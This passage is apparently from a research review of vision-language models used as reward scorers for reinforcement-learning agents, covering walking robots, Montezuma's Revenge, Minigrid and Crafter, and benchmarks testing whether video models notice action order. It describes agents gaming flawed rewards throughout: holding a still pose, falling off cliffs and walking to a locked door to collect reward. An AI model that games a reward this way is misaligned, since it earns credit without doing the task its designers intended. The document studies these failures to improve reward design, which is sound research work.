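Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that eight frames are not necessarily too many. In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used eight-frame windows but started a new one only every four steps, so each frame fell into about two windows instead of eight. They also adapted AnimateDiff to the simulator in several ways. The table shows the true walking reward over five runs for three versions of the model.

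| Version of AnimateDiff | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 145.8 ± 48.2 | 60.2 ± 8.8 |
| Adapted with 20 still images | 174.7 ± 42.7 | 117.9 ± 49.7 |
| Adapted with walking videos | 111.5 ± 106.4 | 44.6 ± 44.3 |

The first row is almost identical to the 2024 results, including the spreads, so it probably reports the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication. Still images show what the simulated dog looks like but not how it moves, yet training the model on them nearly doubled the dog's walking reward. Training on 20 videos of walking gave no improvement. The spreads are wide, but the dog result suggests that the original scorer did poorly on this movement task partly because it had trouble recognising an unfamiliar body in individual frames.

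The 2025 team chose its window and noise settings by checking that a good walking video received a higher reward than a poor one. This avoids training a policy for every setting, but the result depends on which poor video is used. If it shows a dog falling over, a setting that gives high reward for standing still can pass. Adding a video of a frozen pose would help the check catch static exploits.

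The 2024 team warns in its limitations section that TADPoLe could make an agent stay still for some prompts, because the score may depend more on the noun than on the rest of the phrase. With "a dog walking", a motionless dog already matches "dog". The team presents this as a possibility and doesn't link it to the frozen ViCLIP dog, but the explanation would also fit that case. The Minecraft results were similar, in that a clear view of the target was often enough for a high score.

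### Image and video scorers on the same walkers

In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) compared single-image and video rewards more systematically. They rewarded agents with the cosine similarity between a sentence and either one image, encoded by SigLIP, or the last eight frames, encoded by the video model InternVideo2. The agents had four simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a stick figure), and all learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour.

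The team tried four training methods with both scorers. The table shows their published results, averaged over seven walking and running tasks and three standing tasks. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means as good as an expert. Each task result comes from ten training runs.

| Training method | Moving, image | Moving, video | Standing, image | Standing, video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
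| IQL | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| TD3+BC | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| TD3 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| World model | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

For the last two methods, the video scorer was much better on tasks that involve movement and the same or worse on standing. The two scorers also differ in training data and design, but if InternVideo2 were simply the stronger model, it should have helped with standing too. This pattern is the best evidence among these walking experiments that scoring clips helps with movement.

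The first two methods show no such benefit, probably because they keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the reward has less influence. The training method also mattered on the four-legged walking task, where the video scorer produced 0.28 with TD3 and 0.92 with the world model, a network that predicts what would happen next so that the policy can train on its predictions.

We can't tell from better walking scores how the image-scored agents failed, and Mazzaglia and colleagues don't say whether those agents froze. Learning from recordings also limits exploits, because most of these policies can't try a new pose and collect the scorer's reward for it. The policies trained in the world model can try new behaviour, but only in imagined footage.

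### Adding a clip score to a task reward

In the 2026 *MVR* experiments, Luo and colleagues (a separate group from the one behind TADPoLe) trained humanoids in the simulator for ten million steps. They used HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks, and added each visual score to the simulator's own task reward. Some results are below, out of a maximum of 1,000, with the spread over three runs.

| Task | Task reward alone | With CLIP, one frame | With RoboCLIP | With MVR |
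|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 927 ± 2 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 749 ± 57 |
| Climb stairs | 283 ± 121 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 209 ± 166 |
| Sit on a chair | 822 ± 101 | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 861 ± 19 |
| Balance on a board | 257 ± 54 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 300 ± 58 |

Adding the frame score nearly eliminated running. The team attributes this to a static exploit, in which the agent returns to one posture. That explanation fits running but not walking or sitting. The frame score did no measurable harm to walking, which also requires alternating legs, but a lot of harm to sitting, which is a pose.

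Clip scoring was no guarantee of improvement either. RoboCLIP, which here used ViCLIP and paid once per episode, scored below the task reward alone on four of these five tasks, though often within the spread. MVR uses ViCLIP too, but it turns the clip scores into a reward at every step. It trains a small network $f$ to rate the robot's state, so that the average rating over a clip ranks clips as ViCLIP does. It then compares the current state $s$ with states $s'$ from the ten best-scoring clips so far:

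$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The table therefore compares reward rules as well as scorers. A version of MVR that used CLIP on images did worse than the video version, which is a fairer test and favours clips.

The training algorithm also had a large effect. RoboCLIP's original code scored 8 on running, while the version with ViCLIP and a newer algorithm scored 501. The algorithm probably explains most of that difference, since MVR worked about as well with RoboCLIP's old video network as with ViCLIP.

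When the team removed the task reward and kept only the visual one, learning collapsed, and the humanoid scored 1.5 on running and 7.7 on standing. The cause may be the reward formula rather than ViCLIP. The formula takes the logarithm of a number below 1, which is negative, and because $f$ stays between −1 and 1, the reward never rises above about −0.13. If an episode ends when the robot falls, as it does in many walking simulations, the agent gets the highest total reward by falling at once. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't describe what these agents did, but even a perfect clip scorer would have the same problem under the same rule.

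*NIL* (2025) trained a simulated Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid robot, to walk like the figure in a generated video. On a measure of speed and stability where an expert scored 400, the robot scored 369.6 when trained with only a video-similarity score, though its motion didn't look plausible. It scored 328.4 with only an image-based overlap score and 363.6 with only terms that smooth its movements. Since smoothing alone did almost as well as the video score, this measure is little help in judging whether the video score taught the robot to walk like the figure. The rewards differed more clearly in their error against motion-capture recordings of walking, which was 56.8 with the video score alone, 101.6 with the image score alone and 93.5 with smoothing alone. The full combination reduced the error to 46.4. Removing the image score from that combination raised it to 82.9, while removing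 the video score raised it only to 54.3.

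## Game agents following ordered instructions under CLIP and X-CLIP

A walking robot repeats one movement, but many tasks require different movements in a fixed order. For example, a player who needs a key to open a door gains nothing by reaching the door first. If a scorer ignores order, an agent can earn reward for the last step without doing the earlier ones.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and traps, is a common test for rewards based on instructions. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used the game to test a reward network, and *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended the same kind of network. On 15 separate tasks from the game, agents trained with the extended network succeeded more often on average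 than agents trained with the original.

In *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (later retitled *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*), Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) argue that short tasks like these hide the damage a faulty reward can do, because its errors have little time to build up. They wrote 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, starting with "climb down the middle ladder". They also used Minigrid, where the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order in a grid of nine rooms, and Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, where the instructions led towards mining a diamond.

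### One frame or a trajectory, with the same backbone

The team adapted two existing reward designs. Pixl2R, a frame scorer, compares the current frame with the current instruction. ELLM-, a clip scorer, compares the instruction with the changes over a recent stretch of the agent's trajectory.

Each design needs a pretrained network, or backbone. Pixl2R needs only one image, so it used CLIP. For ELLM-, the team tried both X-CLIP, which learned from videos and text, and CLIP with a recurrent network that processes the frame vectors one at a time. The team trained all of these further on expert play, with 80,000 matched pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

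They then tested the scorers on recordings, accepting a pair as a match if its score passed a threshold. The table shows precision, the percentage of accepted pairs that really matched. All the scorers accepted 95% to 98% of the true matches.

| Scorer | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, current frame | 83.4 | 69.9 | 98.0 |
| CLIP, trajectory | 88.4 | 72.6 | 98.5 |
| X-CLIP, trajectory | 80.4 | 17.2 | 21.0 |

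X-CLIP, the backbone trained on video, performed worst of the three. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cartoonish graphics hurt its performance, but CLIP was tested on the same graphics. X-CLIP also did nearly as well as CLIP in the game with the least training data and failed in the two with the most, which could point to a problem in how it was trained. The paper also lists an F1 score of 85 for the trajectory version of CLIP on Crafter, but the reported precision of 98% and recall of 97% should give a score of about 98.

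After this test the team dropped X-CLIP and trained agents only with CLIP, so the study doesn't show how agents behave under a scorer pretrained on video. It does compare one frame with a trajectory using the same backbone, which the RoboCLIP and ViCLIP experiments did not.

### Agents did better without the scorers

The success measure, borrowed from Crafter, combines the agent's success rates $s_k$ on the $N$ instructions:

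$$\text{Score} = \sqrt[N]{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_N)} - 1.$$

This favours agents that make some progress on many instructions over agents that master a few. All the agents below used PPO, a standard training algorithm, and received the game's own reward. The exploration bonus, DEIR, rewards the agent for reaching situations new to it.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
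|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| Frame scorer | 0.142 ± 0.003 | 12.4 ± 2.4 | 9.4 ± 0.0 |
| Trajectory scorer | 0.150 ± 0.004 | 19.4 ± 10.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 |
| Frame scorer and bonus | 0.176 ± 0.009 | 17.4 ± 0.5 | 10.4 ± 1.0 |
| Trajectory scorer and bonus | 0.178 ± 0.029 | 31.0 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 1.2 |

The trajectory scorer has the higher average in every comparison, though several of the gaps are within the spread. The clearest gap is in Minigrid with the exploration bonus, where the agent has to do things in order, so this is reasonable evidence that using several frames helped there. But the agent scored 55.6 with the bonus alone. Adding the trajectory scorer lowered that score by nearly half, and adding the frame scorer lowered it by more than two thirds.

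The Montezuma scores are all very low. Scores in the other two games exceed 1, so the success rates there must be percentages. If the same is true for Montezuma, an agent that always completed three of the 97 instructions and never the others would score about 0.15. The agents trained for eight million frames, while mastering the game takes about a billion.

Crafter is the weakest evidence against the scorers because the instructions were a handicap. They didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked, for example, so even a perfect scorer might have made the agent worse at the game.

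The reward rule may also explain some of the harm. With both scorers, the agent received the cosine similarity as reward at every step, up to a total of 2.0 per instruction, and then moved on to the next instruction. Suppose an agent that stands still scores 0.25 against every instruction. It would reach the limit for each instruction in eight steps, so it could get through all 97 in 776 steps without moving. Adding frames prevents this only if idle footage then scores close to zero.

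### Reversed, negated, swapped and truncated pairs

The altered pairs mentioned earlier, which kept high similarity scores, come from this study. Huang and colleagues reversed the footage or negated the instruction, changing "do" to "do not do". They also joined two matching pairs of footage $\tau$ and instruction $l$ into $(\tau_1+\tau_2,\ l_1+l_2)$, then either swapped the order on one side, as in $(\tau_2+\tau_1,\ l_1+l_2)$, or cut one side short, as in $(\tau_1,\ l_1+l_2)$.

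They also reworded some instructions without changing the meaning, to check that the scores stayed high when they should.

The paper plots the scores without giving the numbers. The scorers separated matched pairs from unrelated ones, but they also gave high scores to altered pairs, particularly those with negated instructions. They did so even though the team had trained them with similar pairs as wrong answers. This suggests that training on such negatives may not fix a scorer, though the paper doesn't report what share of the training data they made up.

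Some of these alterations matter more for exploits than others, because an agent can produce reversed, swapped or unfinished footage but can't rewrite its instructions. The failure on negation is a problem for a designer who wants to forbid something, but an agent can't exploit it if its instructions list only things to do. One of the truncated cases is also debatable, since a high score for $l_1$ alone seems right if the footage shows the agent completing $l_1$ and then doing something else.

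Reversing the clip is a fairer test of the trajectory scorer, but even a frame scorer could pass it on some instructions. For example, a reversed clip of "climb down the middle ladder" ends with the player at the top, so the last frame alone shows that the player didn't follow the instruction.

### Falling off cliffs and walking to a locked door

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents in Montezuma's Revenge collected reward and found that it came from large areas of the room, including from falling off cliffs. Agents also favoured easy rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, over ones that needed good timing. One instruction is "walk left when the laser gate disappears", and an agent that walks left without waiting for the gate still makes the right movement. This is a motion exploit if the scorer rewards it, but the team doesn't report how often agents did this.

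In games where the camera view changes, the team instead measured the number of steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal. Some rewards came too early, making them false positives. In Minigrid, many came too late or not at all, which the team attributes to Minigrid's abstract shapes being unlike anything in CLIP's original training data.

To study these errors without the quirks of a particular network, the team built simulated scorers for Montezuma's Revenge that read the agent's position directly from the game:

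- The perfect scorer paid only when the agent reached the right place for each instruction, in the right order.
- The imprecise scorer kept the order but also paid a smaller reward for coming within a certain distance of the right place.
- The order-blind scorer paid for any instruction at any time.

An agent that followed every instruction still earned the maximum reward from the scorer that ignores order. The table shows how often agents left through the correct door in three rooms, and the area under the learning curve, which is higher when an agent learns faster. The exploration bonus here was RND, which also rewards unfamiliar situations.

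| Agent | Learning curve | Success |
|---|---:|---:|
| No bonus, no scorer | – | 0% |
| Perfect scorer | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 100% |
| Bonus | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Bonus and perfect scorer | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| Bonus and imprecise scorer | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and order-blind scorer | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

With the scorer that ignored order, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although the door was locked and the agent had no key. It could get that reward quickly, while the larger total required a long series of jumps it had not yet learned. Even the exploration bonus rarely changed this behavior.

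The agent is exploiting the order of the instructions, and a better view of each movement would not prevent this. It did walk left to the door, so a short clip of it would deserve a high score for that instruction. To withhold the reward, the scorer would need evidence in the clip that the agent lacked the key, or a record of the earlier instructions. The learned scorers in the main experiment went through the instructions in order, which blocks this shortcut, but they could move on before the agent had done anything, as in the example of standing still.

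Agents trained with the imprecise scorer fell off cliffs, as they did with the learned scorers. An agent falling past a platform can come close enough to the right place to be rewarded, and agents trained this way fell more often. Even with the perfect scorer, the instructions led the agent round by a ladder and a conveyor belt, whereas agents with only the exploration bonus found a shorter route by jumping straight to a rope.

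*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, treats rewards for following instructions as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. By that argument, an agent will eventually escape these traps. The 2024 appendix makes a more cautious claim about whether training must converge on the best policy, and does not attempt a proof. A guarantee about the best policy is also of little use if the agent is still stuck at a locked door when its training budget runs out.

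### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

A false negative is a low score for behaviour that does the task. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are more common and more harmful. They say earlier work on ELLM had instead blamed a failed training run on false negatives, at an average rate of 11%.

Their theory sorts attempts into successes and failures. Let $P$ be the probability of success, $g$ the average total reward of a success and $b$ that of a failure. Then the expected reward is

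$$J = Pg + (1-P)b = b + (g-b)P.$$

If $g$ and $b$ stay fixed, the slope of $J$ is $(g-b)$ times the slope of $P$. False positives raise $b$, so training pushes the agent towards success less strongly. Huang and colleagues' own derivation also had a second term, proportional to $b$, which they interpreted as pushing the policy in the wrong direction. They have since marked that proof as deprecated after a reviewer found a problem with it.

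False positives and false negatives of the same size reduce the gap $g-b$ equally. If a success should receive a reward of 1 and a failure 0, a false positive that gives a failure 0.2 reduces the gap to 0.8, and so does a false negative that lowers a success's reward by 0.2. Huang and colleagues say that false negatives don't change the gap, but this is true only if failures lose as much reward as successes do, for instance because both kinds of attempt pass through the same subgoal.

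A better argument is based on when the agent meets each error. Nearly every attempt fails at the start of training, so the agent mostly learns which failures earn more reward than others, a difference that the formula averages out. A false positive near the starting point attracts the agent immediately, while a false negative has no effect until the agent reaches the place where it should have been rewarded. According to a later version of the analysis, an agent that gets almost no reward changes its policy more or less at random, which is slow but doesn't steadily lead it to the wrong place.

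The team also ran an experiment to compare the two errors. One simulated scorer left out x% of the subgoal rewards. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of x% of the positions on the map. Agents did worse with the second. However, the same x doesn't produce the same amount of error in both. In a room with ten subgoals worth 1 each and a thousand possible positions, setting x to 10 would remove one unit of reward in the first case and add ten in the second.

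They also treat an agent with no scorer as one whose scorer has only false negatives. With the exploration bonus, that agent got out every time, and the agents with false positives did not. Without the bonus, however, the agent with no scorer never got out, while the perfect scorer brought success to 100%. They published no runs of the two faulty simulated scorers without the bonus. The nearest evidence is in the 2023 paper, where a learned scorer with many false positives helped plain PPO agents solve some rooms they had struggled with alone, though with modest success rates.

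False positives are probably worse for an agent that already explores well, because they pull it away from a search that was working. A flawed reward can still help an agent that has no other guidance.

### A binary reward with a penalty for frequency

The team's remedy, BIMI ("binary mutual information"), changes the reward rule but not the scorer. The binary part gives no reward until the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$, then gives one reward and moves to the next instruction, so an agent can no longer accumulate small rewards by standing around.

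The team chose the threshold so that at least 90% of true matches would pass. (The published pseudocode uses the 90th percentile of the true matches' scores, which would pass only about a tenth of them, but the recall figures fit the stated aim.) A threshold chosen this way limits false negatives but doesn't guarantee few false positives. On Minigrid, X-CLIP with this kind of threshold accepted 97% of true matches, but 83% of all the matches it accepted were false.

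The second part makes an instruction pay less if the scorer keeps accepting it. Mutual information measures how much the footage reveals about which instruction the agent is following, and an instruction that seems to match everything reveals very little. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf 1\{p(l_k\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\} - p(l_k),\ 0\big),$$

where $p(l_k\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score, the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $p(l_k)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which instruction $l_k$ passed. An instruction that passed on 2% of steps pays 0.98, and one that passed on 60% pays 0.4.

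This penalty works against static exploits, because holding a misleading view makes the instruction pass more often, which lowers its reward in the next round. But a brief error, such as falling off a cliff, may pass on very few steps and still earn almost the full reward. The penalty also lowers the reward for correct behaviour that has to continue. A running robot should match "running" at almost every step, so its reward would fall towards zero.

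The table gives the scores for both designs.

| Reward | Montezuma, frame | Montezuma, trajectory | Minigrid, frame | Minigrid, trajectory | Crafter, frame | Crafter, trajectory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain similarity | 0.142 | 0.150 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Binary part only | 0.137 | 0.151 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| BIMI | 0.162 | 0.156 | 37.5 | 33.7 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| BIMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 0.279 | 57.8 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 13.2 |

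Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 44.5% from BIMI. Nearly all of that comes from Minigrid, where the frame scorer's result tripled. The average change over the other two games is slightly negative, since small gains in Montezuma's Revenge don't make up for losses in Crafter. In Crafter, the agent has to keep drinking water to survive, and the frequency penalty reduced the reward for doing so.

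The exploration bonus alone scored 0.174, 55.6 and 19.8 in the three games. Adding BIMI raised the score substantially only in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with both took the key in the first room more often and BIMI gave very little reward for falling off cliffs. If we read the scores as before, the gain is equivalent to completing about five of the 97 instructions instead of three. In Minigrid, BIMI mostly undid the harm the plain scorers had caused, and in Crafter the agents would still have done better without instructions.

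BIMI also removed the trajectory scorer's advantage in Minigrid, where changing how the reward was calculated made more difference than giving the scorer more frames. With plain similarity as the reward, the trajectory scorer led by 19.4 to 12.4. With only BIMI's binary part, the frame scorer was slightly ahead, and it stayed ahead with the full method.

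## Tests of whether video models notice the order of actions

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents kept walking to a locked door because researchers had built a scorer that ignored the order of actions. Researchers can check learned scorers for the same fault without training an agent. They collect videos that show the right actions in the wrong order, or a movement played backwards, and see how a model scores them. If the model wrongly gives one of these videos a high score, an agent that can produce similar footage could earn reward for it.

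These tests can't show whether training would lead an agent to the errors they reveal. A policy mostly repeats behaviour that has already earned reward, so it may never come across the sequence that the scorer wrongly rewards. It may also find errors that no test covers, because agents produce footage that the tests don't include, such as the jerky early clips that made MineCLIP's scores unreliable.

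### Benchmarks that a single frame can solve

For years, most tests of video models barely involved order. If a question asks which sport a clip shows, for instance, one frame of the pitch is enough. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) credits two earlier papers with showing that models could often solve video-language benchmarks without any information about time: one by Buch and colleagues, and *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* by Lei, Berg and Bansal.

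*Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) traces the problem to training captions. A caption usually describes what a few frames show, so a model can learn to predict it from those frames and neglect the rest. The paper measures how much the other frames help:

$$T = L(\text{one frame}) - L(\text{all frames}),$$

where $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the words of the caption. Models trained on videos with a high $T$ understood video better. When $T$ was low, adding more training data didn't help.

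In *Paxion* (2023), Wang, Blume and colleagues responded to the same weakness with tests that models can't solve by recognising objects alone. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024) wrote in *ViSTa Dataset* that the Paxion results showed video-language models relied too much on recognising objects. ViSTa extends this kind of test to whole sequences of actions to find out whether such models can supervise an agent.

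### ViSTa and the fork in the sink

ViSTa has more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. Over 3,000 come from a simulated home, more than 900 from the real world and 53 from Minecraft. The tasks have eight levels, numbered by how many actions the video contains. A model scores each video against several descriptions, and the description with the highest score counts as its answer.

The permutation problems directly test whether a model notices the order of actions. In one video, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up. In another, they pick the fork up, put it back and turn on the water. The actions and objects are the same, so the model has to use the order to match each video to its description. Most of these problems have three videos, but those with two actions have two.

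Wybitul and colleagues tested three models. For CLIP, they averaged the vectors of 32 frames. ViCLIP, which provided the reward in the frozen-dog example, took eight frames. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received 16 frames and wrote notes on each, then rated the candidate descriptions using only those notes.

The paper plots its scores without giving exact values. On the permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did clearly better on short sequences, but its score began to fall after four actions and had dropped by about half at eight. It also had instructions that the order of actions mattered more than naming the right object. CLIP and ViCLIP had no such instructions, so the comparison somewhat favours GPT-4o.

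CLIP's result is unsurprising because averaging the frames discards their order. CLIP could still have solved some of these problems from single frames. For example, only the first fork video should contain a frame of someone lifting the fork while the water runs. But the team made the longer simulated videos by joining clips from different recordings, so clues like this may often be missing or misleading.

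Frame counts also limit the other two models. With eight actions in a video, ViCLIP gets about one frame per action, and a single frame of a hand on a fork often can't show whether the hand is picking it up or putting it down. RoboCLIP keeps only some of the frames from a whole episode, so it could have the same problem.

ViSTa also has general sequence problems, in which the candidate videos contain different actions and objects. CLIP did well on these, even with eight actions, and improved with more frames. Even with only eight frames, CLIP did much better than ViCLIP. The team attributes this to CLIP's larger size, since the two models otherwise differ little. The comparison therefore can't show whether ViCLIP's video training helped or hurt, because a larger network may recognise objects such as forks and sinks more reliably. A CLIP model of ViCLIP's size, also given eight frames, would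 be a better control.

Some of the single-action results matter just as much for rewards. All three models recognised objects well, but CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly at judging whether someone had performed an action correctly. One problem contrasts heating a banana with putting it in a microwave without turning the microwave on. An agent rewarded by a model that misses this difference could leave the microwave off and lose little reward. Even GPT-4o struggled with heating and cooling.

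The models also did worse on simulated footage than on similar real footage. The team filmed close real-world copies of nine simulated videos in which someone picks an object from a cluttered table. Every model made at least one mistake on the simulated videos and none on the real ones. Most agents in this field train in simulators, so the models would be scoring them on the kind of footage where they make more mistakes.

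### Reversed, frozen and missing footage

Some newer tests use pairs of videos that look alike except in their timing. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 600 such pairs, each with two questions whose correct answers differ between the two videos. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, failed to tell these videos apart. If a reward model made the same mistake, an agent told to shake a cup could earn reward by holding it still, which would be a static exploit.

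The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The second column measures the ability closest to what a reward requires, because the question stays the same while the behaviour changes.

| Model | Single answers | Same question, both videos | All four answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 60.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
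| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave at least one wrong answer on about 40% of the questions. The models received only one frame per second, which could miss a quick shake, but Li and colleagues report that giving them more frames helped little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved roughly half of the pairs that tested which event happened, but only about a third of those that tested how it happened, such as how fast or how forcefully.

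Video models make similar mistakes with reversed footage. *ArrowGEV* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, to find the moment of an event such as "opening a door", then played the video backwards so that the door closed. The model still marked a stretch of the reversed video that overlapped with the event. The request probably encouraged this, since asking when a door opens implies that it does. Asking whether the door opens would have been a fairer test of a reward model.

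In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported nothing odd about a reversed video of someone pouring water into a cup. No agent could exploit that error, because water doesn't flow upwards. But a robot can close a door when its task is to open one, so reversed videos are most useful for testing rewards when the reversed action is physically possible.

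In a test from the same paper, models watched 100 first-person videos, each with a segment cut out, and had to describe only the actions that remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 38% of cases and GPT-5-nano in 32%. When they could choose the right sequence from a list, they scored 70% and 64%. The low scores on description are worrying for rewards, because a model that fills in missing steps could credit an agent for steps it skipped.

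People also misjudge reversed video. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. Back-and-forth movements were hardest, with 61.1% correct overall, so a scorer that fails on a reversed clip of such a movement may fail only because the clip is ambiguous.

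### What happens when the frames are shuffled

Another common test shuffles a video's frames before giving them to the model. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 51 video benchmarks and found that models typically kept 96% of their accuracy. That could mean that the models ignore order or that the questions don't depend on it.

Their detailed results suggest that the questions are a large part of the explanation. The figures in the table appear to be for Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. Vinoground, like TimeBlind, uses pairs of videos that differ in timing. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) introduced AoTBench, which uses videos whose meaning changes when they are played backwards. TVBench was also designed to test understanding of time, while Video-MME-v2 is a general benchmark.

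| Benchmark | Accuracy with frames in order | Share of accuracy kept after shuffling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vinoground | 82% | 66% |
| AoTBench | 77% | 70% |
| TimeBlind | 71% | 61% |
| TVBench | 63% | 48% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 36% | 128% |

Shuffling the frames lowered scores a lot on the four tests about time, so this model uses order when a question requires it. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) adds that a drop after shuffling doesn't show how a model detects the order. The model may use movement in the pixels, or timestamps and position codes attached to the frames.

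A model can also ignore order where order seems to be useful. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Qwen3-VL recognised emotions in 55.1% of clips with the frames in order and 55.4% with the frames shuffled. Specialised models trained only on video lost a lot of accuracy when the frames were shuffled. The order of the frames may therefore carry useful information that Qwen3-VL doesn't use, although the specialised models may also have done worse simply because shuffled video was unlike their training data.

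Sadhu and Cooper tested whether further training makes models rely more on order. They trained several open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions about colliding objects in computer-generated scenes. The table shows the percentage of 105 new questions that two sizes of Qwen3-VL answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Frames in order | Frames shuffled | No frames |
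|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, before training | 37.1 | 40.0 | 17.1 |
| 8B, after training | 41.9 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| 4B, before training | 16.2 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| 4B, after training | 35.2 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

After training, the 8B model did no better with the frames in order than with them shuffled; the two scores, 41.9% and 42.9%, differ by one question. It also improved more with no frames than with ordered frames, so part of the gain probably came from better guessing or from answering in the right format. The smaller 4B model did gain an advantage of 12.4 points from frame order (95% interval 2.7 to 22.0).

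The 8B result is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffled frames still show where the objects are, which may be enough to answer some questions. The researchers didn't check which questions require order. With only 105 questions, the test could also miss a moderate benefit from ordered frames. Still, the 4B model was an exception, since 38 of 41 comparisons across models, training methods and question sets showed no clear advantage for ordered frames.

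Rewarding correct answers can make a model less sensitive to order. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way and measured how often its answer stayed the same after shuffling. The share started at about 75–78% and jumped to 91% within roughly a dozen training steps. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a correct answer stayed the same after shuffling. The share of unchanged answers fell to 67% with $\lambda = 1$ and to 48% with $\lambda = 2$. Accuracy fell from 82% to 61% and 55%, respectively. Xu interprets the drop in accuracy to mean that the shortcut had inflated the original figure.

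Some of the lost accuracy may come from the penalty's incentives rather than from the loss of a shortcut. In the right format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer that stays correct after shuffling earns $1 - 1 = 0$, so the model earns more by giving a wrong answer to any question that doesn't depend on order. A safer penalty would apply only to questions whose answer changes with the order.

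### Scores of the strongest models in 2026

The best recent models do much better than CLIP and ViCLIP, though results vary a lot by model and test. *TempCloze* (Pei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the beginning and end of a video, and the model must pick the missing middle from four clips. In the "event" version, the wrong clips show other parts of the video. In the "timing" version, they start too early, start too late or run too long. In the "development" version, they play the right segment backwards, rearrange it or repeat a short piece of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

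| Model | Event | Timing | Development |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed1.8, with reasoning | 95.1 | 76.9 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 68.1 | 37.4 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.5 | 39.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of 21 open models | 34.0 | 26.5 | 37.0 |
| People | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

ByteDance's Seed1.8 nearly matched people at rejecting reversed and rearranged clips, which is good evidence that a current model can perceive how an action develops. But it also saw the surrounding video, and a reversed middle clip may fit badly with the clips on either side. A reward model usually has only the agent's footage and a sentence.

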